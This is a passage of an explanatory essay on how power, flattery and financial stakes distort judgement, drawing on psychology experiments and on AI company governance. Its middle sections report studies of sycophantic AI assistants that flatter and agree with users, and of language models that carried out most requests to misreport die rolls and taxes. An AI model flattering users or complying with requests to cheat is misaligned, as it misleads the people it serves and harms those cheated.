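### Why powerful people discount advice

Good advice can still correct someone who misreads the evidence. In *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (2011), See, Morrison and colleagues examined in four studies whether power makes people less willing to take advice. In the first, working professionals rated their own power and confidence, and their coworkers rated how well they took advice. In the second, participants reported how powerful they were and completed an advice-taking task. The last two were experiments that varied participants' power.

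People with more power took less advice in all four studies. This seemed to be in large part because they were more confident in their own judgment and so saw less need for anyone else's. Farnam Street's *The decision making flaw in powerful people* notes that the more powerful participants in the fourth study were also less accurate in their final judgments. Their extra confidence therefore didn't come only from knowing more.

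Researchers usually measure advice-taking by how far someone moves towards the adviser's estimate:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A manager who first estimates a cost at 100, hears 140 from an adviser and settles on 110 has given the advice a weight of 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. To see why low weights are costly, suppose that the manager and the adviser are equally accurate, each with a typical error of 20, and that their errors are unrelated. If w is the weight on advice, the typical error of the final estimate is

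20 × √((1 − w)² + w²)

The error falls to 14.1 when the manager gives advice a weight of 0.5. It is 15.2 at a weight of 0.3 and 18.1 at 0.1. Even a modest weight on advice helps the manager a lot, but most of the benefit is gone at 0.1.

*Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) reported that participants who felt powerful discounted advice from experts and novices alike, while other participants gave experts more weight. This seemed to be partly because those who felt powerful also felt competitive with their advisers. Participants who felt they were cooperating with their advisers made better use of expertise. Harvard University has since found that Gino committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. That is a reason to want an independent replication before relying on this result, although the broader finding that power reduces advice-taking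 does not depend on this paper.

Confident people who take little advice may be more likely to win promotion, which could explain the result of the workplace survey. Such selection can't explain the difference in the experiments that varied power. The survey found the pattern among people at work, and the experiments showed that power can produce it, but no single study in the series did both.

These tasks mostly measure how accurate people's judgments are, not what people think they owe to others, but they bear on the part of John Stuart Mill's claim about correction. A manager whose view of fairness has drifted needs somebody else to point it out, and these studies suggest the manager may give the objection little weight. The calculation above also assumes that advisers are honest. If they shade their estimates towards what the manager already thinks, their errors are no longer independent,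 and even a manager who listens carefully will learn less.

### Flattery at the top

Mill thought flattery was one reason power distorted judgment. The best field evidence on this comes from *Set up for a Fall* (Park, Westphal and Stern, 2011), which surveyed the chief executives of US companies with more than $100 million in sales and the directors and senior managers who dealt with them. Most of these directors and managers did not work for the chief executives. The main analysis covered 451 chief executives, and 3,135 of the directors and managers replied.

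Park and colleagues asked these people how often they had exaggerated in the past year. On average, they had overstated the chief executive's insight into a strategic issue 3.64 times, and had expressed agreement they did not fully feel with the executive's view on such an issue 3.31 times. At that rate, a chief executive with ten such acquaintances would receive roughly 36 inflated compliments a year on strategy alone. One manager, interviewed beforehand, recalled praising a chief executive for leading a company through a difficult period, without mentioning that improving industry conditions might have been the real reason it came through.

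To measure overconfidence, Park and colleagues subtracted the other respondents' average rating of an executive's judgment and leadership from the executive's own rating. The study then followed the companies over several years. It found a chain of associations:

1. Executives with higher social status, measured by things like board seats, elite education and club memberships, received more flattery. The difference was greatest when the people around them had low status.
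2. Those who received more flattery were more overconfident.
3. When their companies performed badly, the overconfident executives were less likely to change strategy.
4. Companies that changed strategy less went on to perform worse.

The links are moderate. The simple correlation between flattery and overconfidence was 0.24, so the two shared about 6 per cent of their variation. The correlation between flattery and later changes in strategy was −0.29.

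In the same study, the amount of flattery an executive received was almost unrelated to what the same colleagues thought of the executive's ability (a correlation of −0.03). An executive who took frequent praise as a sign of respect would therefore have had almost no basis for doing so. Earlier research that Park and colleagues cite found that people readily recognise flattery aimed at someone else but are less suspicious when they are the target.

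The number of negative reports executives received, on matters such as company performance or competitors, was not related to how much flattery they received. This makes it less likely that flattery worked by keeping them from learning about problems. Park and colleagues think that overconfident executives knew about the problems but blamed them on market conditions or poor execution by subordinates.

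Boards did eventually correct the problem. Among companies that were performing poorly, an increase of one standard deviation in flattery eventually raised the likelihood of the chief executive's dismissal by 64 per cent. This is a relative increase, so a 10 per cent chance of dismissal would become about 16 per cent. But the board usually acted after the company had suffered, and the people who had flattered the executive did not necessarily face consequences.

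Since all 451 participants were chief executives, the study can't show whether becoming one makes a person more overconfident. It shows how overconfidence varied with flattery among people who already had power. Park and colleagues did not assign flattery at random, and overconfident executives might attract flatterers. The results held when they controlled for narcissism and, for 313 executives, for overconfidence in the previous period, but these controls can't rule out every unmeasured difference. The executives' inflated beliefs were also about their own ability, and someone can overrate their strategic judgment without thinking that whatever suits them is good for everyone.

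Flattery can damage a leader's reputation. *Too Naive to Lead* describes 13 studies with 4,612 participants, in which observers often thought that leaders who did favours for flatterers had naively fallen for the flattery. This could make leaders more careful when they know that others are watching, but not when someone flatters them privately, such as after a board meeting.

### Assistants that agree with the user

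An AI assistant may tell a chief executive what the executive wants to hear, even though it has no career to protect. Developers train their models partly on people's ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly. The result is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users or praise them more than the facts warrant.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Myra Cheng and colleagues, was released in 2025 and published in *Science* in 2026. It tested how AI sycophancy affects people's judgment of their own conduct. The 11 AI models it examined endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than human advisers did, including in cases that involved deception or other harm. In three experiments, more than 2,400 participants then considered a personal conflict with the help of either a sycophantic model or a less agreeable one. Some discussed a real conflict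 from their own lives.

After a single exchange with the sycophantic model, people were more convinced that they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and preferred it. This is closer to self-serving bias than most of the evidence from executives, because people were judging disputes in which they had a stake. The experiments show that the adviser affected people's conviction, but they can't show who was right in each conflict, because the models answered from one side's account.

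Political opinions respond in a similar way. In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (2025), Steve Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 participants on four political topics. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. The agreeable chatbot also raised people's opinion of their own intelligence and empathy relative to others. Participants considered it unbiased and the challenging one biased. Much of its effect on attitudes came from presenting facts on only one side, which, as with the chief executives' acquaintances, did not require lying.

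*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths, 2026) shows why even true examples can mislead. In the experiment, 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule about sets of numbers with an AI system's help. Suppose someone sees 2, 4, 6 and guesses that the rule is "rising even numbers", when any rising numbers will do. If the AI responds with 8, 10, 12, the example is correct and the person reasonably becomes more confident, but they have learned nothing about whether the guess is too narrow. An example such as 3, 7, 20 would have exposed the mistake. Participants who received unbiased examples found the rule about five times as often as those who used an ordinary chatbot. The ordinary chatbot inflated confidence about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic.

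An executive who asks an assistant for evidence that a strategy is working could run into the same problem. But the participants in these experiments were members of the public. The researchers did not select them for holding powerful positions or give some of them more decision rights than others, so the experiments do not show whether politicians, executives or the leaders of AI companies would respond in the same way. Powerful people might be more affected, because they are already confident and hear a lot of agreement, or less affected, if they give a machine's advice as little weight as they give other people's.

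Another reason the effect on amplification is uncertain is that anyone can use a sycophantic chatbot, whereas Mill's flatterers gathered around the powerful. If chatbots increased everyone's self-serving bias by the same amount, people would disagree more about what is fair, but the powerful would be no more biased relative to others than before. In the notation used earlier, with invented figures, D might rise from 8 to 12 between people with equal rights and from 16 to 20 where one side decides, so the difference between the two situations would remain 8.

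A flattering assistant may do more damage when one person decides alone, because that person has no equal partner whose objections might undo some of it. Researchers could test this by taking an experiment that compares sole with equal decision rights and randomly assigning participants an agreeable or a critical assistant.

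## People who set the rules for a machine

A flattering assistant influences decisions that its user still makes in person. Developers and operators also make decisions for people they never meet, by setting rules, goals or training examples that a system then applies. The person who sets the rules for automated lending decides the outcome of thousands of applications before they are submitted, whereas a loan officer sees each application before refusing it.

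This distance could make people behave less fairly, or it could change what they think is fair, and one can happen without the other. Konow's model of self-deception shows how the two could even move in opposite directions. In the invented example used earlier, a dictator dividing $10 took $8 and believed that $7 was fair. Suppose that acting through a machine halves the discomfort of taking more than seems fair. The best choice then satisfies

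3 − y/4 = ½(y − φ) = ½(φ − 5)

so y, the amount taken, rises to $8.50, while φ, the amount the dictator believes is fair, falls to $6.75. The dictator takes more but deceives themselves less, because there is less guilt to argue away. If machines work like this, finding that people behave more selfishly through them doesn't show that their beliefs have shifted. Lois and Riedl's computer bargained for people without taking instructions from them, so their experiment doesn't settle the question either.

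### Rules, examples and broad goals

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied how honestly people report through a machine. Participants watched ten die rolls in private and earned one US cent for every point reported. Honest reports would earn about 35 cents on average, and ten sixes would earn 60. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine in one of three ways:

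- Reporting in person: about 95 per cent were honest.
- Explicit rules: participants told the machine which number to report for each of the six possible rolls. About 75 per cent were honest.
- Training examples: participants chose one of three sets of past reports for the machine to learn from. One set was accurate, one was sometimes inflated, and one contained only sixes. About 50 per cent were honest.
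- Broad goals: participants set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", with five settings in between. About 15 per cent were honest.

A second experiment let 801 people choose whether to use the machine. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to deniability, since someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to write "if the roll is a one, report a six". A dial with intermediate settings also makes it easy to choose a little dishonesty, but the main findings held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers themselves.

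A developer's training goal, such as keeping users talking, is more like the dial than the list of rules. The result for broad goals is therefore the most worrying one for AI, although the participants could gain only a few cents and cheated only the researchers.

The experiments measured conduct, not beliefs about the common good. A die roll also leaves no room for interpretation. Köbis and colleagues asked about moral emotions at the end but found no clear pattern in the answers. People may simply have found it easier to do something they knew was dishonest when they didn't have to spell it out.

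### Machines that rarely refuse

Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a language model. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that people asked for more cheating from the model than from the human agent. In a later experiment, participants reported earnings taxed at 35 per cent, with the tax going to the Red Cross. They intended the machine to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and the human agent 85 per cent, a small but statistically significant difference.

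Human and machine agents differed much more in how often they complied. Across the two tasks, people carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95 per cent of such requests in the die-roll task and 60 per cent in the tax task. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions, did more to stop the models from cheating than a general reminder about fairness and integrity. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

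Compliance matters for Mill's claim because a refusal is a form of correction. A manager who asks a hundred clerks to mislead customers will probably hear objections from many of them and may have to think again, but will hear none from a compliant system. Köbis and colleagues did not test whether refusals change what people think is fair.

### When acting through a machine makes people fairer

Other experiments have found the opposite effect on conduct. In *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented* (2018), de Melo, Marsella and Gratch describe four studies in which people made fairer decisions in ultimatum games and negotiations when they acted through a programmed agent than when they dealt with others directly. The researchers think programming an agent leads people to take a broader view of the situation. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial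 intelligence* (2026) cites a game in which group members risk a loss unless they reach a shared target. Groups succeeded more often when members chose or programmed agents to play for them.

Training a machine can have a similar effect. According to Washington University in St. Louis, Lauren Treiman and colleagues ran five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants playing an ultimatum game for a few dollars. People who thought they were training an AI system were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when it cost them money. They kept doing so after learning that the training had ended.

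These tasks differ from the die-roll experiments in ways that could explain the conflicting results. In an ultimatum game or a negotiation, the other person can refuse, so a fair offer may also be prudent. And someone who rejects a low offer is resisting another person's greed, which doesn't show how they would behave if they could keep more for themselves. The effect of a machine on people's conduct seems to depend on how they instruct it and on whether anyone affected can refuse.

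### Diluting each person's influence

Many AI systems learn from thousands of people, each of whom contributes very little. *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) tested how this affects the choices people supply as training data. In an online experiment with students in Germany, 127 dictators each chose 30 times between two ways of dividing points with the same partner. They knew from the start that an algorithm would learn from these choices and make a 31st, which would determine half of the players' earnings.

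The researchers varied how much each dictator influenced the algorithm. The last column shows how often dictators chose the selfish option when it was better for them and worse for their partner.

| Source of the training data | Pair affected by the algorithm's choice | Selfish choices |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator alone | The dictator's own | 66% |
| The dictator alone | A different pair | 69% |
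| The dictator and one earlier dictator, equally | Both dictators' pairs | 80% |
| The dictator (1 per cent) and 99 earlier dictators | The dictator's own | 80% |

Sharing influence with one other person increased selfish choices by about as much as sharing it with 99, and both increases were statistically significant. Dictators who were ahead of their partner gave the partner's points 39 per cent of the weight in their choices when they had full influence, and 25 per cent when they had 1 per cent of the influence.

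The dictators in the second row of the table could earn nothing from the algorithm they trained, yet they behaved much like dictators who trained one for themselves. This counts against the explanation that people with little influence took more in the first 30 rounds because they couldn't secure much from the algorithm later. Klockmann and colleagues conclude that these people took more because they felt less responsible. However, with only about 30 dictators in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference between the first two rows.

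People with undivided influence over the algorithm were the least selfish, which runs against a simple fear of concentrated control. Maaser and Stratmann found a similar pattern in committees, where misleading recommendations were most common among members with equal votes. But in the algorithm experiment, all 127 dictators had the sole right to make the first 30 divisions, so the experiment varied their influence over a machine and not their power over their partner. It also didn't ask them what they thought was fair.

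Klockmann and colleagues asked three of the groups to predict the choices of an algorithm trained by other dictators. Average predictions did not differ clearly between the groups, so diluted influence did not seem to make people think worse of others. Dictators who expected more selfish choices also acted more selfishly themselves, but this link was unclear among those with 1 per cent of the influence. Klockmann and colleagues suggest that these dictators did not need other people's selfishness as an excuse.

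In an AI company, this kind of dilution is more likely to affect the many people who rate a model's answers than the executive who decides what the ratings should reward. The executive might still make excuses by thinking that the model learned its behaviour from everyone else, though this is a guess based on an experiment on students.

### What outsiders think a machine may do

If people relax their standards for machines, someone who delegates a selfish decision might sincerely think it acceptable. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, tested whether the public holds machines to a looser standard. They asked 1,153 people in the UK to rate 11 ways of splitting £10 in a dictator game. Half the participants rated splits chosen by a person, and the rest rated splits that the person had left to a large language model, the kind of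 AI behind chatbots.

People rated an equal split as the most appropriate choice whether or not the model made it. But they rated eight of the 11 splits as less appropriate when the model made them. On a scale from −1 to 1, the biggest drop was 0.21, for giving the other person £4. The rating of the equal split fell by almost as much, so people seemed to dislike the delegation itself as well as any greed.

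The raters had no stake and earned a bonus for matching the most common answer, so their ratings are a fair guide to the prevailing norm. The ratings suggest that people generally don't accept delegation to a machine as an excuse for a selfish division. Niszczota and Antoniou did not ask people who stood to gain from delegating, so they can't show whether such people judge themselves more leniently.

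### Choosing a principle for an AI helper

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) asked people with a stake in the outcome to choose a general principle. The researchers, from the AI company DeepMind and the University of Oxford, ran five online studies with 2,508 people and analysed data from 2,101 of them.

Each participant harvested trees in a group of four. The researchers said that every tree would add to the participant's bonus, but in the end they paid everyone the maximum. The other three members were computer programs, although in four of the studies participants thought they were people. Some fields had many more trees than others. An AI assistant would add to the harvest, and the participant alone decided how:

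- Help the worst-off: the assistant collects trees for the members with the poorest fields.
- Maximise the total: the assistant collects as many trees as possible, which means working in the richest fields.

A random draw determined whether participants knew their own field when they chose a principle or learned it only afterwards. Those who learned it afterwards chose behind a veil of ignorance like the one in Kittel and colleagues' tax experiment. After the harvest, everyone chose a principle again, this time for an imagined round in a randomly chosen field. The table compares people behind the veil with people who knew their field. Brackets show 95 per cent confidence intervals.

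| Study | People recruited | Odds ratio for choosing to help the worst-off | Odds ratio for keeping a principle that no longer paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 239 | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) | 8.6 (2.3 to 34.0) |
| Larger repeat | 890 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) | 3.8 (1.9 to 7.7) |
| Live game with moving figures | 891 | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) | 3.3 (1.1 to 10.5) |
| Participants knew the others were programs | 253 | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) | No clear difference |
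| Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | 235 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

An odds ratio of 2.6 is a substantial effect. For illustration, if 40 per cent of people who knew their field chose to help the worst-off, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 63 per cent of people behind the veil did so. Weidinger and colleagues report that most people behind the veil did choose to help the worst-off.

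The larger repeat also tested how firmly people held to their choices. Some participants had chosen to help the worst-off and then drew a rich field, where maximising the total would pay them more. Among them, 66 per cent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their field. The veil made no such difference among participants who had chosen to maximise the total and then drew a poor field, as only 29 and 33 per cent of the two groups kept that principle. However, the second round was imaginary, so keeping a principle required little sacrifice.

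This experiment comes closest to choosing an AI system's values with a stake in the result. Participants were told that their own earnings depended on the result, and they set a general principle in advance, which an AI assistant then applied to a whole group. Both principles were defensible, so participants had room for interpretation that a die roll doesn't give. A developer who writes behaviour rules for a model is in a similar position, but usually knows which rules suit the company.

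It is less clear whether knowing their field changed what participants believed. Many who knew their field probably chose the principle they expected to earn them more, so it isn't surprising that most dropped it when a new field made a different principle more profitable. People who sincerely believed in a principle should have been more reluctant to give it up. But the new field also gave them a new interest, and they might have sincerely changed their minds again. Konow's second round, in which dictators divided money between strangers, avoided this problem.

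The participants' explanations also suggest open self-interest. In four of the five studies, people who knew their field were clearly less likely to mention fairness when explaining their choice. If they had adjusted their idea of fairness to suit themselves, they would probably have mentioned it just as often. However, the researchers counted only references to fairness, equality or equitability, so they would have missed a sincere argument that a larger total was better for the group.

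The experiment doesn't test amplification either, because one person decided for the group both with and without the veil of ignorance. It shows that having a stake affects the principle people choose for an AI system. To find out whether power adds to that effect, researchers would have to compare these participants with others who had an equal say.

### Looking away from the explanation

People can also protect a convenient view by not finding out how a system works. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, a 2025 working paper, Alex Chan of Harvard Business School had participants act as loan officers and decide whether to approve real $10,000 loans. They could see an AI system's prediction of whether the borrower would default and an explanation for it. When the explanation showed that the system had penalised borrowers for being women or not being White, participants were more likely to override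 its profitable recommendation.

Some participants earned a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others earned $1 if the loan was repaid. The second group asked for predictions more often but also avoided explanations more often. Altiorem's summary of the research, *Preference for explainable AI*, puts the increase in avoidance at 8.8 percentage points, or 19.5 per cent. These figures imply that avoidance rose from about 45 to 54 per cent.

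The effect faded when Chan presented the explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographic details. This suggests participants were avoiding uncomfortable facts about discrimination, not just extra reading. In a second experiment, people also undervalued explanations that would have made their predictions more accurate, so ordinary misjudgment probably accounts for some of the avoidance.

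Chan's findings are closer to self-serving bias than the die-roll results are, because a loan officer who never sees the explanation can still sincerely believe that the system is fair. But the participants chose what to look at, not what the system should aim for, and Chan infers their motives from what they avoided.

### A lender with two fairness measures

People who choose what a lending system should aim for have plenty of room for interpretation. Hsiao, Roth and colleagues note in *Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* that a system often cannot satisfy competing definitions of fairness at once. People's preferences also vary. In *I think this is fair* (2025), 26 participants matched fairness measures to personal characteristics that an AI system might treat unequally. Only six used the same measure, or combination of measures, for every characteristic.

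Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. A credit score places each applicant in a strong band, where 90 per cent would repay, or a weak band, where 40 per cent would. These rates are the same in both groups, but 800 people in group A are in the strong band, compared with 400 in group B. The lender earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $1,000 on each default.

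The lender could use a single cut-off and lend only to the strong band. Or it could ensure that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. Since the lender can't identify everyone who would repay from the score, the second option means also lending to 450 people in group B's weak band.

| Invented result | Single cut-off | Equal chance |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to group A | 800 | 800 |
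| Loans to group B | 400 | 850 |
| Group A's reliable borrowers who get a loan | 90% | 90% |
| Group B's reliable borrowers who get a loan | 60% | 90% |
| Defaults | 120 | 390 |
| Profit | $960,000 | $870,000 |

Both measures are defensible, leaving aside discrimination law, which may rule one out. The single cut-off treats people with the same score alike and leaves fewer borrowers with debts they can't repay. The score fails to recognise some reliable borrowers, and the equal-chance measure stops this from harming those in group B more than those in group A. But the single cut-off earns the lender $90,000 more.

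A manager whose bonus depends on profit might choose the cut-off while believing the other measure is fairer, which would be open self-interest. But the manager's belief could also shift, perhaps starting with which question the manager treats as central, such as whether the system treats equal scores equally. The manager might then think much more about the 270 extra people who would default under the equal-chance measure than about the 180 extra people who would have repaid. Both harms are real, so the manager never has to believe anything false. The manager might also never ask for results by group, much as Chan's participants avoided explanations. Once the system is running, the manager doesn't see the individual refusals that might prompt a rethink.

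Researchers do not yet seem to have tested this directly. They could do so in five steps:

1. Randomly decide which measure earns each participant more.
2. Give some participants the sole right to choose the measure. Pair the others with someone who has the opposite interest, and let a coin toss settle whose choice the system follows.
3. Have everyone choose a measure for their own lender.
4. Have them choose one for a different lender, where they gain nothing.
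5. Pay them for correctly predicting which measure most uninvolved people would choose.

The fourth step is the main test of belief. It measures how many people choose the single cut-off for the other lender. D is the percentage who do so among people who earned more from the single cut-off, minus the percentage among people who earned more from the equal-chance measure. With invented figures, D might be 55 − 45 = 10 points when participants have equal rights and 67 − 43 = 24 points when they decide alone, so amplification would be 14 points. This version of D compares only people who have some right to decide, so resentment among the powerless can't inflate it. With 400 people in each of the four groups, the standard error would be about 5 points, and the test would usually detect a 14-point difference.

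Comparing the third and fourth steps would show how far people knowingly served their own interests. If 80 per cent of the sole deciders who profit from the cut-off choose it for their own lender, but only 67 per cent choose it for the other one, the 13-point gap suggests that some knowingly chose it for their own gain. Researchers could isolate the effect of the machine by having another randomly chosen group approve or refuse applications one at a time, with the same money at stake, before answering the same questions about the other lender.

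Researchers can't randomly change which measure is profitable at a real bank, but they could ask its staff to rank the measures before anyone has calculated the profits, and again afterwards. Babcock and colleagues similarly varied when people learned their side in the injury case. A shift towards the more profitable measure would suggest bias, unless the staff had learned something new about the borrowers in the meantime.

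## AI developers and their view of the public interest

The manager of a lending system makes rules for thousands of applicants, while the leaders of the largest AI companies decide how a model will treat hundreds of millions of people and how quickly to build a more capable one. Many of them describe this as a service to humanity. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 for that purpose. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. These leaders meet all four conditions in Mill's claim to some degree, which makes distortion more likely but doesn't show that it has happened.

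### Who has the final say

Control is most concentrated where founders hold special voting shares. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have a majority at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis runs DeepMind but couldn't outvote them. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, belongs to SpaceX, which Musk also runs.

OpenAI and Anthropic gave formal power to people who are supposed to put each company's mission first. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation kept the right to appoint the company's directors, although it owned only about a quarter of the shares. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose most of the board.

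Formal power may matter little in a crisis. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors were leaving. Employees can evidently decide a dispute when almost all of them act together, and chief executives can have more power than the company's rules give them.

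Engineers usually have far less control. They choose many details, such as which examples go into a training set, but executives decide what a model is for, who may use it and when to release it. Engineers who disagree can mostly only ask for changes or leave, and neither gives them the right to make these decisions. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, nearly a thousand employees urged the two companies to resist US military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. Jacob Coxon left before warning publicly about the race to build self-improving AI. Umoh, in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, describes this choice in the economist Albert Hirschman's terms, "exit" and "voice".

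### What they stand to gain

The sums involved are far larger than those in laboratory experiments. Local News Matters reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was questioned in court about a $30 billion fortune from the company. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Junior employees have a financial stake too. Karpf kept seeing advertisements for entry-level jobs at Anthropic paying around $400,000 a year.

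Reputation also matters, especially for a company that presents itself as the careful one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explains the company's reasoning in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He writes that a company that builds AI responsibly can push its competitors to do the same, and so leave the world with less risk than if the company didn't exist. He calls this a "Race to the Top". When recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become more interested in the practice.

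Amodei's theory, which may be right, also makes Anthropic's success a public good. He thinks the strategy works better if the company is ahead of its competitors, so winning customers and reducing risk can look like the same activity. He acknowledges a tension, because being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic to see which effect is larger, so the answer is open to interpretation. Amodei adds that the company would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely, but the people who would have to reach that conclusion are among those with the most to lose from it.

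Journalists, rivals and former employees object to these leaders' decisions almost daily, even if the leaders' own AI assistants tend to agree with them. Few of these critics can overrule the leaders, though, and laws requiring outside audits are only beginning to take effect. Customers can punish a company quickly for a bad product, but a company that misjudges risks to the public may face no consequences for years.

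### Experts and the public

If having a stake in AI distorts developers' view of the common good, they should see AI differently from people without such a stake. The Pew Research Center compared 1,013 AI experts with 5,410 US adults in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Of the experts, 56 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. The experts were also about three times as likely to expect AI to benefit them personally. The two groups largely agreed on regulation, and most people in both worried that the government would do too little.

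A gap of 39 points looks like strong evidence of bias, but selection alone could produce it. People who expect good things from AI are more likely to make a career of it. Let p be the share of optimists in the population, and suppose that an optimist is r times as likely as anyone else to become an AI expert. Then

share of optimists among experts = r × p ÷ (r × p + 1 − p)

If 17 per cent of the public are optimistic about AI, and optimists are six times as likely as other people to become AI experts, then 55 per cent of experts will be optimistic without anyone having changed their mind. The ratio of six is invented, but the result is almost exactly what Pew found. The experts also know more about AI, so some of their optimism may be justified. They differ from the public in other ways too, including income and the high proportion of men. Among the experts, men were more optimistic than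 women.

Comparing experts with each other is more informative than comparing them with the public, because differences in general knowledge of the field are less likely to explain the result. Roughly six in ten experts at universities had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with about four in ten at private companies. A stake in the industry could explain this gap. But researchers who distrust companies may also avoid working for them, and those inside may know about precautions that outsiders can't see.

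Most of the experts Pew surveyed also don't run AI companies. The survey therefore offers some evidence on Madison's hypothesis that having a stake biases judgment, but very little on whether having the right to decide makes the bias worse.

### Rules written by the public

Anthropic and OpenAI have each compared their own rules for a model with what members of the public would choose. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues described an experiment that Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. It had four steps:

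1. About 1,000 US adults proposed rules for an AI chatbot and voted on one another's proposals.
2. The researchers turned the most widely supported proposals into a constitution, a list of written principles that a model learns to follow.
3. They trained one model on this constitution and another on Anthropic's own.
4. They compared the two models.

The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour rather than prohibiting bad behaviour. The model trained on it showed less social bias than the other model in a test covering nine characteristics, such as age and religion, and the two were about equally capable.

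None of these differences suggests that Anthropic had written rules to suit itself. However, the participants voted only on how a chatbot should behave, not on prices, the use of personal data or the speed of development, where the company's interests and the public's are more likely to conflict. A developer has the most room to prefer a convenient answer on questions that divide people, and the researchers left out proposals that did so, including opposing ones on whether AI should put the collective good ahead of individual rights.

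For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to contentious requests, and compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI reported broad agreement. Where participants disagreed with the document, the company adopted some changes and declined or postponed others, so it still decided which disagreements mattered. Outsiders could look for self-serving bias by estimating what each proposed change would cost OpenAI and checking whether it was more likely to decline the expensive ones.

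Anthropic's staff wrote a much longer constitution, published in January 2026. In it, they concede that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. They would be unlikely to write that if they had completely persuaded themselves that the present arrangement was best for everyone. Still, admitting to a pressure in general is easier than noticing it in a particular decision. When Babcock and colleagues warned disputants about bias, the disputants expected to find it in their opponents.

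### OpenAI's nonprofit and the founder's journal

OpenAI began as a nonprofit partly because its founders feared what could happen if one person or a profit-making company controlled advanced AI. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that by 2017, the founders had decided they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers. Musk, one of the founders, wanted control. The others refused, and he left the board in 2018. OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and Microsoft invested $13 billion in it over the next few years. In 2024, Musk sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning the charity's mission and profiting from it.

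The self-serving reading is that people who stood to get rich from a for-profit company came to think that humanity needed one. Brockman's private journal gives this some support. *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Brockman wrote its title question days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. In another entry, quoted by Local News Matters, Brockman expected "a very nasty fight" and thought Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end".

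Brockman's journal is unusually good evidence of what he believed, because he had no obvious audience to persuade. It suggests that he recognised he wasn't being honest with Musk, which fits Acton's view of power better than Mill's. But misleading a co-founder is different from misjudging the public interest. Brockman could have known he was misleading Musk and still have sincerely believed that a for-profit company was the best way to develop AI safely.

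In January 2026 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to end the case without a trial. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk's best evidence* (2026) describes her reasoning: some of the diary entries might be innocuous, but on one interpretation they supported Musk's claim of fraud. OpenAI replied the next day in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), accusing Musk of picking out fragments and pointing to remarks from 2017 in which he had himself discussed turning the nonprofit into some kind of company.

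Those remarks bear on the sincere reading, which is that donations could not have paid for OpenAI's advanced models. Musk later fought the restructuring, but in 2017 he agreed that OpenAI needed investors, so the argument was not just an excuse invented by the people who stayed. Musk also had a personal interest in agreeing, because he hoped to be in charge. A need for money in 2017 does not justify every later change, such as lifting the cap on investors' profits.

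Musk's account of the public interest deserves the same scrutiny. By the time he sued, he had founded a competitor, and OpenAI's lawyers argued that he wanted to damage a rival. But the money at stake, up to $150 billion, would have gone to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, not to him.

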